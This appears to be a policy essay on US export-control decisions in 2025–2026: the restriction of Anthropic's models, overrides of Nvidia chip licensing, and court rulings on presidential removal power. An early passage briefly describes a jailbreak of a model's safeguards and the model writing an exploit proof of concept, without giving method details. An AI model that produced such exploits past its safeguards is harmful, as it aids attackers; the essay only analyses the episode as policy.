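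Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centered on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", programs that show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of known flaws. On June 30 the company acknowledged that Fable had also written one proof of concept. It added that all eight other models it tested could write the same one, including the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

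That result supports Anthropic's case but does not prove it, because an exercise that eight weaker models can do is easy. It doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on difficult software, where Mythos finds flaws that weaker models miss. A better test would use the technique on flaws that only a model of Mythos's class can find. The officials' alarm was justified if Fable exposed those flaws, and Anthropic was right if it refused or failed. Anthropic's engineers and the government had time to run such a test during two weeks of talks, but they have published no result that an outsider could check.

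CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Lutnick had treated as inadequate a set of safeguards that his own department's specialists thought highly of. Kessler insisted to the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When the committee pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI but gave no findings.

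### What the evidence suggests about motive

No official has said that they were punishing Anthropic, so any claim that they were is an inference, though it has some basis. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. A source familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". She published her analysis three days after the order, so her involvement can help explain the order only if officials already knew about it.

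Other evidence points to a real security concern. The NSA reportedly wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Officials told Axios that they left other companies' models alone because none had reached Mythos's level. That is at least a coherent reason for treating Anthropic differently. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks. The government also slowed a release by OpenAI, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a summit that month. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding.

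The most likely explanation is that officials were worried about the model and already distrusted its developer, so they gave Anthropic less time and less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they liked. Lutnick's later comments fit this explanation. In September he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He was judging the company's behavior, but an export license is supposed to depend on the item, the user and the use.

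### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. It showed the model to the government first, and officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and named the partners to the government. Altman called the change bad news for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. No official had ordered OpenAI to wait, but the delay lasted 12 days, compared with 18 for the controls on Anthropic.

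In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June 2 order but did not publish it. Several senators demanded information that month in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), which pointed out that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated their settlement out of public view and also raised the GPT-5.6 delay. A developer preparing a model that autumn could learn what the government expected only by asking the officials who might block it.

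The Center for American Progress argues that all this amounts to licensing without a statute. But Lutnick did rely on a statute against Anthropic, although it may not cover hosted models, as Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, has argued in a lawsuit. The government only made a request of OpenAI. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the framework. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government.

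A developer of such a model therefore needs government approval to release it without serious risk, which in practice is a license requirement. The center's claim is right about the most capable models in the summer of 2026, but the evidence comes from only two companies. The claim would look much weaker if a third company released a comparable model without asking the government and faced no consequences.

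The arrangement is also worse for developers than an ordinary license. A license specifies what an exporter may do and for how long, but no such document has emerged for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had no decision to appeal, since it had agreed to a request. It complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

Commerce had a more open option under the law it was already using. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category of the control list to publish the technical characteristics that concern it. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered. Publication might reveal to foreign intelligence services which abilities the government fears most, so some of the standard might have to stay classified. But BIS could still have published the general test and given the classified part to developers with security clearances.

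### British ministers and arms exports

In Britain, a politician has held the power to deny arms exports for decades, under much stricter rules. The secretary of state for business and trade has the legal authority to grant or refuse a license. Officials handle routine applications in the secretary's name, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, and refer sensitive ones to ministers. One of the government's published criteria rules out a license if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law. A company that is refused gets written reasons and has 28 days to appeal.

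British courts have examined how ministers apply these criteria, most thoroughly over arms sales to Saudi Arabia during its bombing campaign in Yemen. In 2016 the head of the licensing office told the business secretary, Sajid Javid, that his own gut feeling was to suspend sales, but Javid let them continue. The exchange became public because the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, took the government to court. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not tried to determine whether earlier Saudi-led air strikes had broken humanitarian law.

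The judges left the decision on whether to stop the sales to ministers, but required them to make it again after considering the question they had avoided. The trade secretary, Liz Truss, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents and resumed licensing in July 2020. The High Court upheld her decision in 2023. Judges also heard secret evidence in closed sessions, where security-cleared lawyers represented the campaigners' interests. A government can therefore let outsiders test classified evidence without publishing it.

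Ministers can make political exceptions even when licensing criteria are published. In September 2024, British ministers suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licenses for exports to Israel because of the risk of violations in Gaza. They exempted parts for the international F-35 fighter program, arguing that stopping the supply would harm allied air forces. The High Court rejected a challenge to the exemption in June 2025 and left the decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Critics can fairly object that ministers set the criteria aside in one of the cases where they mattered most. But ministers had to announce and defend the exception, so the public at least knew about it.

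The British system is an imperfect model for emergencies. Truss's new decision came more than a year after the court ruling, and the best-known cases concern permissions that campaigners wanted to stop, rather than refusals that a company wanted to reverse. "Clear risk" also leaves ministers wide discretion. Still, a similar test would have changed the argument in June. If Lutnick had been required to find a clear risk that Fable 5 would give foreign military intelligence an ability it could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's evidence about the eight other models would have been directly relevant, and he would have had to answer it.

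### The officeholder's share of the fault

One way to sort the faults of June 2026 is by whether they would have remained if the head of an independent agency with Lutnick's powers had received Amazon's report.

The agency head would have had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Every developer's safeguards have some weakness, so the existence of a jailbreak cannot be the standard for withdrawing a model. Anthropic admitted on June 30 that the industry had no common measure and proposed one. The proposed measure would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A developer has an obvious interest in the scores, but these are sensible things to measure. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability.

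The agency head also would not have had to explain the order, test the evidence or set an end date, because the rules for "is informed" letters required none of this. American users would still have been shut off, because that followed from the definition of a foreign person and the immediate effective date. These faults did the most damage, and they came from missing standards and procedures. An agency with technical staff would have been more likely to test Amazon's claim before acting, but Lutnick could have asked CAISI, which was in his own department, to test it.

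Other faults came more from who made the decision. Jassy could take his concern to a cabinet secretary within a day, which is the kind of access Rasser warned about. A smaller company probably could not. The same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist, which gave people a reason to doubt even an honest decision. The settlement also left one politician free to restore the controls if he decided the company had not kept its promises.

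Lutnick's signature did not even make clear who was responsible, although that clarity was supposed to be the main advantage of having an officeholder decide. Bessent took Jassy's call, unnamed officials delivered the ultimatum, Sacks explained the decision to the public, and Kessler defended it to Congress by pointing to CAISI. If a rule had required Lutnick to sign a statement of the evidence as well as the order, Congress would have learned more about who was responsible than it did from the July hearing.

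## Political override of chip export decisions

Lutnick used his own department's authority when he restricted Anthropic's models in June, but several of the biggest chip export decisions since 2025 came from outside the licensing process. The public learned who had made them from company filings, leaks and remarks to reporters.

A political override is a change that a political superior makes to a licensing decision or to the rule behind it. Some overrides follow a procedure written for them. For example, the Defense Secretary could appeal the Thai order for 5,000 H200 chips to the president, who could refuse the license as the last stage of that process. An override is informal when the superior changes the outcome without such a procedure. The president might phone Kessler on day 20 and tell him to refuse. The supplier gets the same answer either way, but the formal route requires a dissenting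 department to give its reasons, while the phone call may leave no record.

| Form of informal override | What the superior does | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a result | Tells the agency to grant, refuse or sit on a case | The result, if the company reveals it |
| Rewriting the rule | Dictates a new policy that changes the answer | The new rule, but rarely who wanted it |
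| Moving the decision | Gives the choice to another office | Little, unless one of the offices complains |
| Attaching a price | Makes permission depend on money or a favor | The price, if either side mentions it |
| Replacing officials | Removes people who would have decided differently | The departures, but seldom the reason |

Rewriting the rule is the hardest of these to classify, because BIS has ordinary authority to change its own regulations and does so under every administration. A rewrite becomes an override when someone outside BIS decides the content of the new rule and BIS only signs it.

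### The H20 chip in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Nvidia's April 15 securities filing. The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese users would put the chips into a supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

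The supercomputer risk is the closest thing to a recorded agency view in the H20 case. It is a specific reason, but it became public through the company's filing, which attributes the decision only to the US government. An outsider could not tell whether BIS's engineers had raised the concern or had been told to find a reason.

By July the government had promised Nvidia its licenses, and Lutnick defended the reversal on other grounds. He told interviewers that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that the administration had made it part of a trade deal over rare earth magnets. The dependence argument is serious, because if Chinese laboratories build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers and the United States keeps something it can later withhold. But the magnets have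 no bearing on whether somebody would put H20s into a supercomputer, and Lutnick did not explain what had happened to that risk since April.

On August 11, President Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from the Chinese sales in return for approval, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Later that month, Nvidia reported that it had received licenses to sell to some Chinese customers. It added that officials had said they expected 15 percent or more of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. ECRA forbids BIS to charge for licenses, so the agency could not have imposed this payment itself.

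Nvidia had shipped nothing under the licenses when it reported its results in August. It put its H20 sales for the following quarter at about $50 million and said that large orders had not materialized. Even if all of those sales had gone to licensed Chinese buyers, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25 percent share

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. He wrote that he had told President Xi Jinping of the decision, that 25 percent would go to the United States, and that the Commerce Department was finalizing the details. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China, and the prosecutor in charge called such chips integral to modern military applications.

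On January 13, BIS followed with a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran describe the rule as formalizing a decision the administration had already made, and the technical limits support that reading. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) gives them as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by the company's own specifications, less than half a percent below the limit. BIS apparently started from a list of products that the White House was willing to sell and set the limits just above them. Agencies often have to turn political decisions into numbers this way, but exporters and senators cannot learn from the limit what danger begins at 21,000 TPP.

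The agency did attach conditions, some of which may reflect its own staff's concerns. Besides the limits on volume and remote use, exporters must certify that their Chinese customers have sufficient security procedures and that making the chips will not divert factory capacity from American buyers (Mayer Brown 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export.

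That last condition is how the government collects its money. Taiwanese factories make the chips and could ship them straight to China, but the rule sends them through an American laboratory first. This makes them imports, on which the United States charges a 25 percent tariff. According to Tang and Tran, BIS required the detour so that the tariff would apply. According to Mayer Brown, the official purpose is to verify the chips' performance. The detour can serve both purposes, but only the tariff requires the chips to enter the United States, since inspectors could verify performance in Taiwan. The arrangement is at least more regular than the H20 deal, because a published instrument imposes the charge and every exporter pays the same rate.

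Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the volume limit would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. By May 11, within four months of the rule, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, close to that limit. None had shipped by then, so the tariff on those sales had raised no money.

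The tariff revenue could still influence future licensing decisions. At an assumed $30,000 each, 880,000 chips would cost $26.4 billion and the tariff would raise $6.6 billion, about 35 times BIS's fiscal 2024 budget. BIS does not keep the money, but the people who direct BIS are also responsible for the federal budget. A licensing officer who recommended denying a large Chinese order would be recommending that her own government give up revenue.

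### Megaspeed and the Entity List

By autumn 2026, the dispute inside the administration had shifted to one buyer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia. American officials suspected it of diverting some of the chips to China, which the company denies. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

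Under BIS's regulations, an interagency committee decides by majority vote which companies to add to the list. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. With the Treasury taking part, three of the departments Bessent named would have been enough, but no vote is publicly known.

IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* summarizes Axios reporting that officials from other departments repeatedly warned Kessler about Megaspeed, and that he answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." People familiar with the discussions said Lutnick resisted listing the company because doing so could worsen trade tensions with China. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also national security adviser, had a memorandum on the company delivered to him. The Commerce Department denies one part of the Axios account, a November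 5 conversation in which Bessent supposedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. If the rest is accurate, Kessler referred a committee's decision to Lutnick, and it remained pending with him.

The criminal case against Megaspeed may better explain the wait, because prosecutors sometimes want regulators to hold back so as not to alert a suspect. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a joint statement in which Commerce and Justice dated their investigation to 2024 and reported an on-site check in June 2025, after which Justice took the lead in a criminal case. But agents had already visited Megaspeed and interviewed one of its executives, so the company knew it was under suspicion. On November 16, President Trump gave a different reason, saying that Lutnick may have held off to avoid angering China, according to Freedom Bunker's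 *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026).

Megaspeed was not the only case. According to *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026), Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Nobody had to overrule a recommendation publicly, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared an unlisted company, forgot it or were told to leave it off.

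Commerce listed Megaspeed on November 23, eleven days after Huang resigned from Nvidia amid reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The investigation was then about two years old. The scandal seems to have changed the political risk of waiting more than it changed the evidence. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a trade expert who thinks the listing's wording could still let the company get many types of AI chips.

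### A BIS rule written by the Treasury

On November 13, Bessent told CNBC that Commerce "has the pen." Two days later, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips, and its press release credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

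The 132-page rule went out in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule in this way and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between departments, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Departments often draft parts of each other's rules but do not normally announce it, so the disclosure suggests that BIS was not proud of the result.

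The Treasury and the president's staff held the effective power over this rule. Formal authority stayed where it was, since neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council has authority to change the Export Administration Regulations. But if Kessler had decided on November 14 that the rule was a mistake, it would probably have been issued anyway, perhaps signed by someone else. If the Treasury and the president's staff had dropped it, BIS would have been unlikely to issue it on its own.

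Bessent's remark about the pen still accurately described the previous months. Commerce could block the Megaspeed listing over the opposition of four other parts of the government, but it lost control of the remote access rule once the president's staff took a side. Neither department's legal authority changed in between, so Commerce's power to refuse lasted only as long as the president did not intervene.

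*New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a dispute between the Commerce Department, which promotes sales abroad, and the Treasury, which wants a tougher line on China. President Trump did not settle the disagreement when asked about his two secretaries on November 16. He said that he "can't say either is wrong or right" and added, "We'll let you know."

This override tightened controls, whereas the H20 and H200 decisions loosened them. Similar pressure from above produced both the November rule and the H200 decision, so an agency that could have resisted the first could also have resisted the second. This complicates the position of anyone who welcomed the rule but deplored the H200 decision.

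Overriding a rule also does not decide the individual cases that fall under it. The November rule leaves applications from data centers to case-by-case review, and the Treasury does not take part in that review. According to WilmerHale, the rule also gives BIS a new power to tell individual companies by letter that they need a license. BIS therefore received wider discretion under a policy it had publicly disowned. If its leaders dislike the rule, they can grant licenses freely or send no letters, and the Treasury would have to override them again in each case.

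The remaining way to control such an agency is to change the people in it. In the days after Huang resigned, White House officials discussed pushing Lutnick out. President Trump then said he had no plans to replace him and that "He's done a very good job," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026). The threat of dismissal may still have had some effect, since Megaspeed went on the list a week later, but the timing alone cannot prove it. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees below him left Commerce over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement. Many may have left for their own reasons, but their departure still makes the next override easier because fewer people remain who could write a convincing memo against it.

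### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump created another possible center of influence when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, and BIS used it in its November press release. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has not worked as an AI researcher or technology executive.

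The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Neither list includes anyone from the Commerce Department, which issues the licenses.

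The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, or until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what role the federal government should play. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The announcement does not give it power to grant, refuse or withdraw a license, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

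A body without legal powers can still decide things if the president acts on its advice, as the Treasury's part in the November rule shows. There is no public sign so far that the force has done so. The rule was the most important chip decision of the autumn and came out six weeks after the force was created, but BIS credited only the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the force begins to steer licensing, exporters will have no procedure for addressing it and no formal decision by the force to appeal. The force's role would be easier to judge if its report proposed either a definite role for it or none.

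### Foreign policy and mistaken agencies

Defenders of political override argue that voters elect a president to run foreign policy, and that chip exports are now a large part of foreign policy toward China. Whether selling H200s would slow Huawei or strengthen the Chinese military depends on how one expects Beijing to behave over ten years. Licensing officers know more than the president about what an H200 can do, but they have no special insight into how Beijing will behave, and they were not elected. By this argument, the president was entitled to end the presumption of denial even if everyone in BIS disagreed.

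I think that is right about the general policy, but it assumes that the president has a policy others can follow.

Bessent complained that Commerce had delayed even though the president had made it very clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above a certain level. The Korea Times quotes him as saying "above H100s," while Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes him as saying "above A100s," an older chip. The H200 is better than either, and the president had approved its sale eleven months earlier. If a cabinet secretary could not describe the policy in line with the published rule, a licensing officer probably had little chance of applying it correctly.

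The defense is weaker still when the decision concerns one company. Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China is a factual question that an election does not settle. A president might reasonably decide to tolerate a known smuggler for a few months during trade talks, but he should have to make that choice himself, with the evidence in front of him, because it weakens a security policy he also announced. According to published accounts, Lutnick made that choice for the president.

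Defenders can also argue that agencies make mistakes that somebody has to correct. One possible example is BIS's old advice that its rules did not cover rented computing power. Chinese companies took advantage of this. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports in November that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by Asia Times, said in June that BIS's failure to enforce some controls had potentially let Chinese companies legally buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a license.

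The permanent staff probably did not cause these serious gaps. The enforcement gap opened after the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before it had a replacement, and BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act. The New York Times reported that Lutnick himself had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's advanced chips. If so, the November override corrected one political appointee on behalf of another. That is a reason for presidents to supervise their secretaries, but only a weak reason for them to overrule licensing officers.

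### Licenses as bargaining chips

The main objection to informal override is that it turns licenses into things to trade. The H20 is a good example, since Lutnick said openly that the chips were part of a deal over magnets. Defenders can answer that American factories, including weapons factories, needed the magnets, and that a president who gives up a minor restriction to get them improves national security overall. That could well be true of the H20, which was weak by American standards.

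A government can comfortably trade away a restriction only if it can do without it, so the other side learns from each trade that the stated danger was negotiable. China then has a reason to create new shortages whenever it wants another restriction lifted. It cited BIS's September 2025 rule on companies owned by listed firms when it restricted rare earth magnets again, and BIS suspended that rule. One episode does not establish a pattern, and China might have restricted the magnets anyway. But an official who announces a chip restriction in 2027 will find it harder to persuade Beijing, or an ally asked to adopt the same restriction, that its purpose is security.

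Charging exporters raises a related problem, because a 15 percent payment does not make a chip that could help build a military supercomputer any safer. If a chip is harmless, the government has no security reason to charge for it. The best counterargument is that a tariff makes the chips more expensive, so Chinese laboratories can afford fewer of them. A published tariff at a uniform rate might have that effect. But the president negotiated this share down from 20 percent to 15 in conversation with one chief executive, which makes it look much more like a price for the president's consent. A smaller exporter without access to him would have had no chance to negotiate.

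## Override under legal rules

A law meant to stop presidents from bargaining with licenses could put the decision outside the president's control, or it could let him override the licensing body but require him to do so in public. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled out most ways of putting such a decision outside his control. Public override is still possible, and the United States has used versions of it for decades in nuclear exports, drug approval and foreign investment.

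### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection allows the president to dismiss an official only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. A commissioner with this protection can expect to keep her seat if she refuses a license that the president wants, so he cannot credibly threaten to fire her.

The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. After Humphrey died, his executor pursued his claim for back pay, and the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC's work was "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not exercise the president's own power. Congress later created many commissions of the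 same type.

In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend this exception to an agency with a single head. The president could dismiss the bureau's director only for cause, and the majority held that this restriction was unconstitutional. After that, Congress could not safely have protected a single under secretary for chip licensing from dismissal without cause, but protecting the members of a five-member commission still looked possible.

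The U.S. Supreme Court removed that possibility in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a 6–3 decision that overruled what was left of *Humphrey's*. In March 2025, President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts held that Trump could do this. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts classed all of this as executive power and wrote that the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises such power for him.

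The ruling itself covers only the FTC, which does not license chips. But Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and refusing an exporter's application under ECRA fits that description closely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar removal protections at dozens of other commissions now seem to be on "precarious legal footing". The president can probably dismiss NRC members at will too, so the dispute over that power is nearly settled.

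The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service attributes the result to the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition goes back to the national banks of the early republic, and a chip licensing commission has no comparable history.

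Roberts also left room for bodies that hold no executive power, such as those that investigate and report to Congress. Congress could therefore probably still create an independent group of engineers to test chips and models, read BIS's licensing files and publish its findings, but the group could not deny licenses. A specialized court for exporters' appeals is less certain, because the majority declined to decide whether tribunals such as the Tax Court may keep their protections. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why the majority's reasoning would not apply to those tribunals too, since the majority treats agency adjudication as executive.

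Roberts defended the ruling on grounds of accountability, writing that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and whom to fire. He added that commissions independent of the president often end up depending on Congress instead. The dissenters replied that the Constitution contains no rule about dismissing officials, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Whichever side is right about the history, Roberts's argument works for chip licenses only if voters can find out that the president intervened. In the overrides of 2025 and 2026, voters often had to rely on leaks and company filings.

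The ruling also creates a risk for anyone drafting a new agency. In earlier cases, the Court struck out the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place. Congress could give a chip commission broad powers because its members had protected terms, and a court could then cancel the protection but keep the powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power to commissions if it had known that presidents would control them. If legislators would rather have no commission than one the president controls, they should write into the statute that the commission loses its powers if a court strikes out its members' protection.

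Rasser's proposal for an AI agency with fixed terms has the same problem, because a fixed term now only limits how long officials can serve and does not protect them from earlier removal. James Madison suggested a similar term in 1789 for the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would have served for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

Congress can still keep a decision from the president entirely by writing it into statute. If a statute banned exports to China of any chip above a stated TPP, the president could not allow them without a new act of Congress. But legislators cannot investigate a buyer near Bangkok, and they would be slow to raise the limit as chips improved.

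### *Arthrex* and the last word for staff

Giving the final decision to career officers, who have civil service protection, would also keep politics out of licensing, but *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) makes that very difficult.

Arthrex, which makes surgical devices, lost a patent when a panel of administrative patent judges found it invalid. The Commerce Secretary appoints these judges, and at the time no higher official could review their decisions. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint "inferior officers", but the president must nominate the more senior "principal officers" and the Senate must confirm them. By 5 votes to 4, the Supreme Court held that inferior officers cannot make the executive branch's final decision in such a case. The justices kept the panels but allowed the head of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, to review any panel's decision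 and substitute his own.

If a statute made a BIS licensing officer's decision final, an exporter or the government could challenge it with the same argument. The officers could still decide all of the roughly 30,500 applications BIS handles in a year, as long as a Senate-confirmed superior could reopen any of them. The superior would not have to read them all, because the remedy in *Arthrex* requires only the power to review.

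Kessler reportedly uses that power when he screens nearly every license. *Arthrex* protects his ability to step in, but it doesn't give him a right to do so without explanation. Congress could require him to state in writing, within a fixed number of days, which recommendation he is reversing and why. The patent office adopted formal rules for its director's reviews in 2024, so such a procedure is workable.

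Staff also have less protection than they may appear to. In his *Slaughter* opinion, Gorsuch points out that civil service safeguards do not cover certain jobs involving policy, and that presidents can add jobs to that category. A licensing officer who decides which Chinese companies may buy chips would be an obvious candidate for reclassification.

### Uranium for Tarapur

The law on nuclear exports lets the NRC refuse a license and lets the president openly override the refusal. The U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* (2010) sets out the steps, which Congress enacted in March 1978. Two years later, they governed a dispute over 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station near Bombay.

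| What the law required | What happened |
|---|---|
| The State Department gives the executive branch's judgment that the export would not harm American security, normally within 60 days | Favorable judgments on March 28, 1979, and May 7, 1980, for the two fuel applications |
| The NRC decides whether the export meets the legal criteria | It could not find that the fuel met them, and voted 4–0 on May 16, 1980 |
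| After a refusal, the NRC publishes its reasons and any separate opinions, and sends the case to the president | The NRC referred the case in the same decision |
| The president may approve the export by executive order if withholding it would seriously harm non-proliferation or otherwise endanger security | President Carter signed the order on June 19, 1980 |
| The president explains to Congress why the export should go ahead despite the NRC's decision, and waits 60 days of session | Carter sent his explanation the same day |
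| Congress may block the export if both chambers vote to do so | The House voted to block it, 298–98, on September 18; the Senate voted not to, 48–46, on September 24 |

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and refused international inspection of some of its facilities. The 1978 law made inspection of all peaceful nuclear facilities a condition of American exports, after a grace period. The State Department thought the grace period covered the Tarapur fuel, because India's agent had applied before September 10, 1979, and reasonably planned to start shipping before March 10, 1980. Nothing had shipped by that date. The commissioners disagreed with the State Department in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), saying Congress had meant the deadline to be a "guillotine" regardless of the exporter's plans.

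Carter did not have to win that argument. The commissioners wrote that their refusal was not a recommendation for or against the sale. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1980), the legal criteria bound only the NRC, and the president had to satisfy a single separate test about non-proliferation and security. The law therefore left experts to decide whether India met the conditions and the president to decide whether American interests justified an exception. BIS's structure does not separate those two decisions.

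In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, President Carter (1980) gave Congress specific reasons for the export. If the United States withheld the fuel, India could claim that Washington had broken their agreement and that it was free to reprocess the American fuel it already held, which would yield plutonium. Carter also wanted closer relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Defenders of presidential override have this kind of foreign policy judgment in mind, and Congress could argue with Carter's reasons because he had written them down.

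The procedure let the president choose a side before the commission gave its reasons. A week before the vote, the State Department announced that he was prepared to approve the export if the NRC did not. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, objected that this amounted to ignoring the NRC's views, whatever they might be. He also noted that there was no emergency, because India had enough fuel to run the reactors until the beginning of 1983.

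But an override under these rules was much harder for Carter than a phone call to an agency would have been. He had to defend the sale during his reelection campaign, and he lost by 200 votes in the House. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode includes a press report that he telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. If two of the 48 senators who supported him had switched sides, the Senate would have blocked the shipment.

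The process also took months, with the Senate voting 131 days after the NRC's decision and 97 days after Carter's order. Congress's 60-day period lasted more than 60 calendar days because the U.S. Code's *Congressional review procedures* exclude any break of more than three days. The delay was tolerable for a power station with fuel in storage, but a similar one would have outlasted the Bangkok buyer's 120-day financing.

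In 1983, the Supreme Court took away Congress's part of this bargain. In *INS v. Chadha*, it struck down a law that let one chamber reverse an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the reversal, and it soon applied the same rule to votes by both chambers. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' manual of rules, Congress has since rewritten several such laws to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As of 2010, the nuclear law still provided for a vote the president could not veto. Had the Senate voted 48–46 against Carter on a joint resolution, he could have vetoed it, and his opponents would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. They had that in the House but were far short of it in the Senate.

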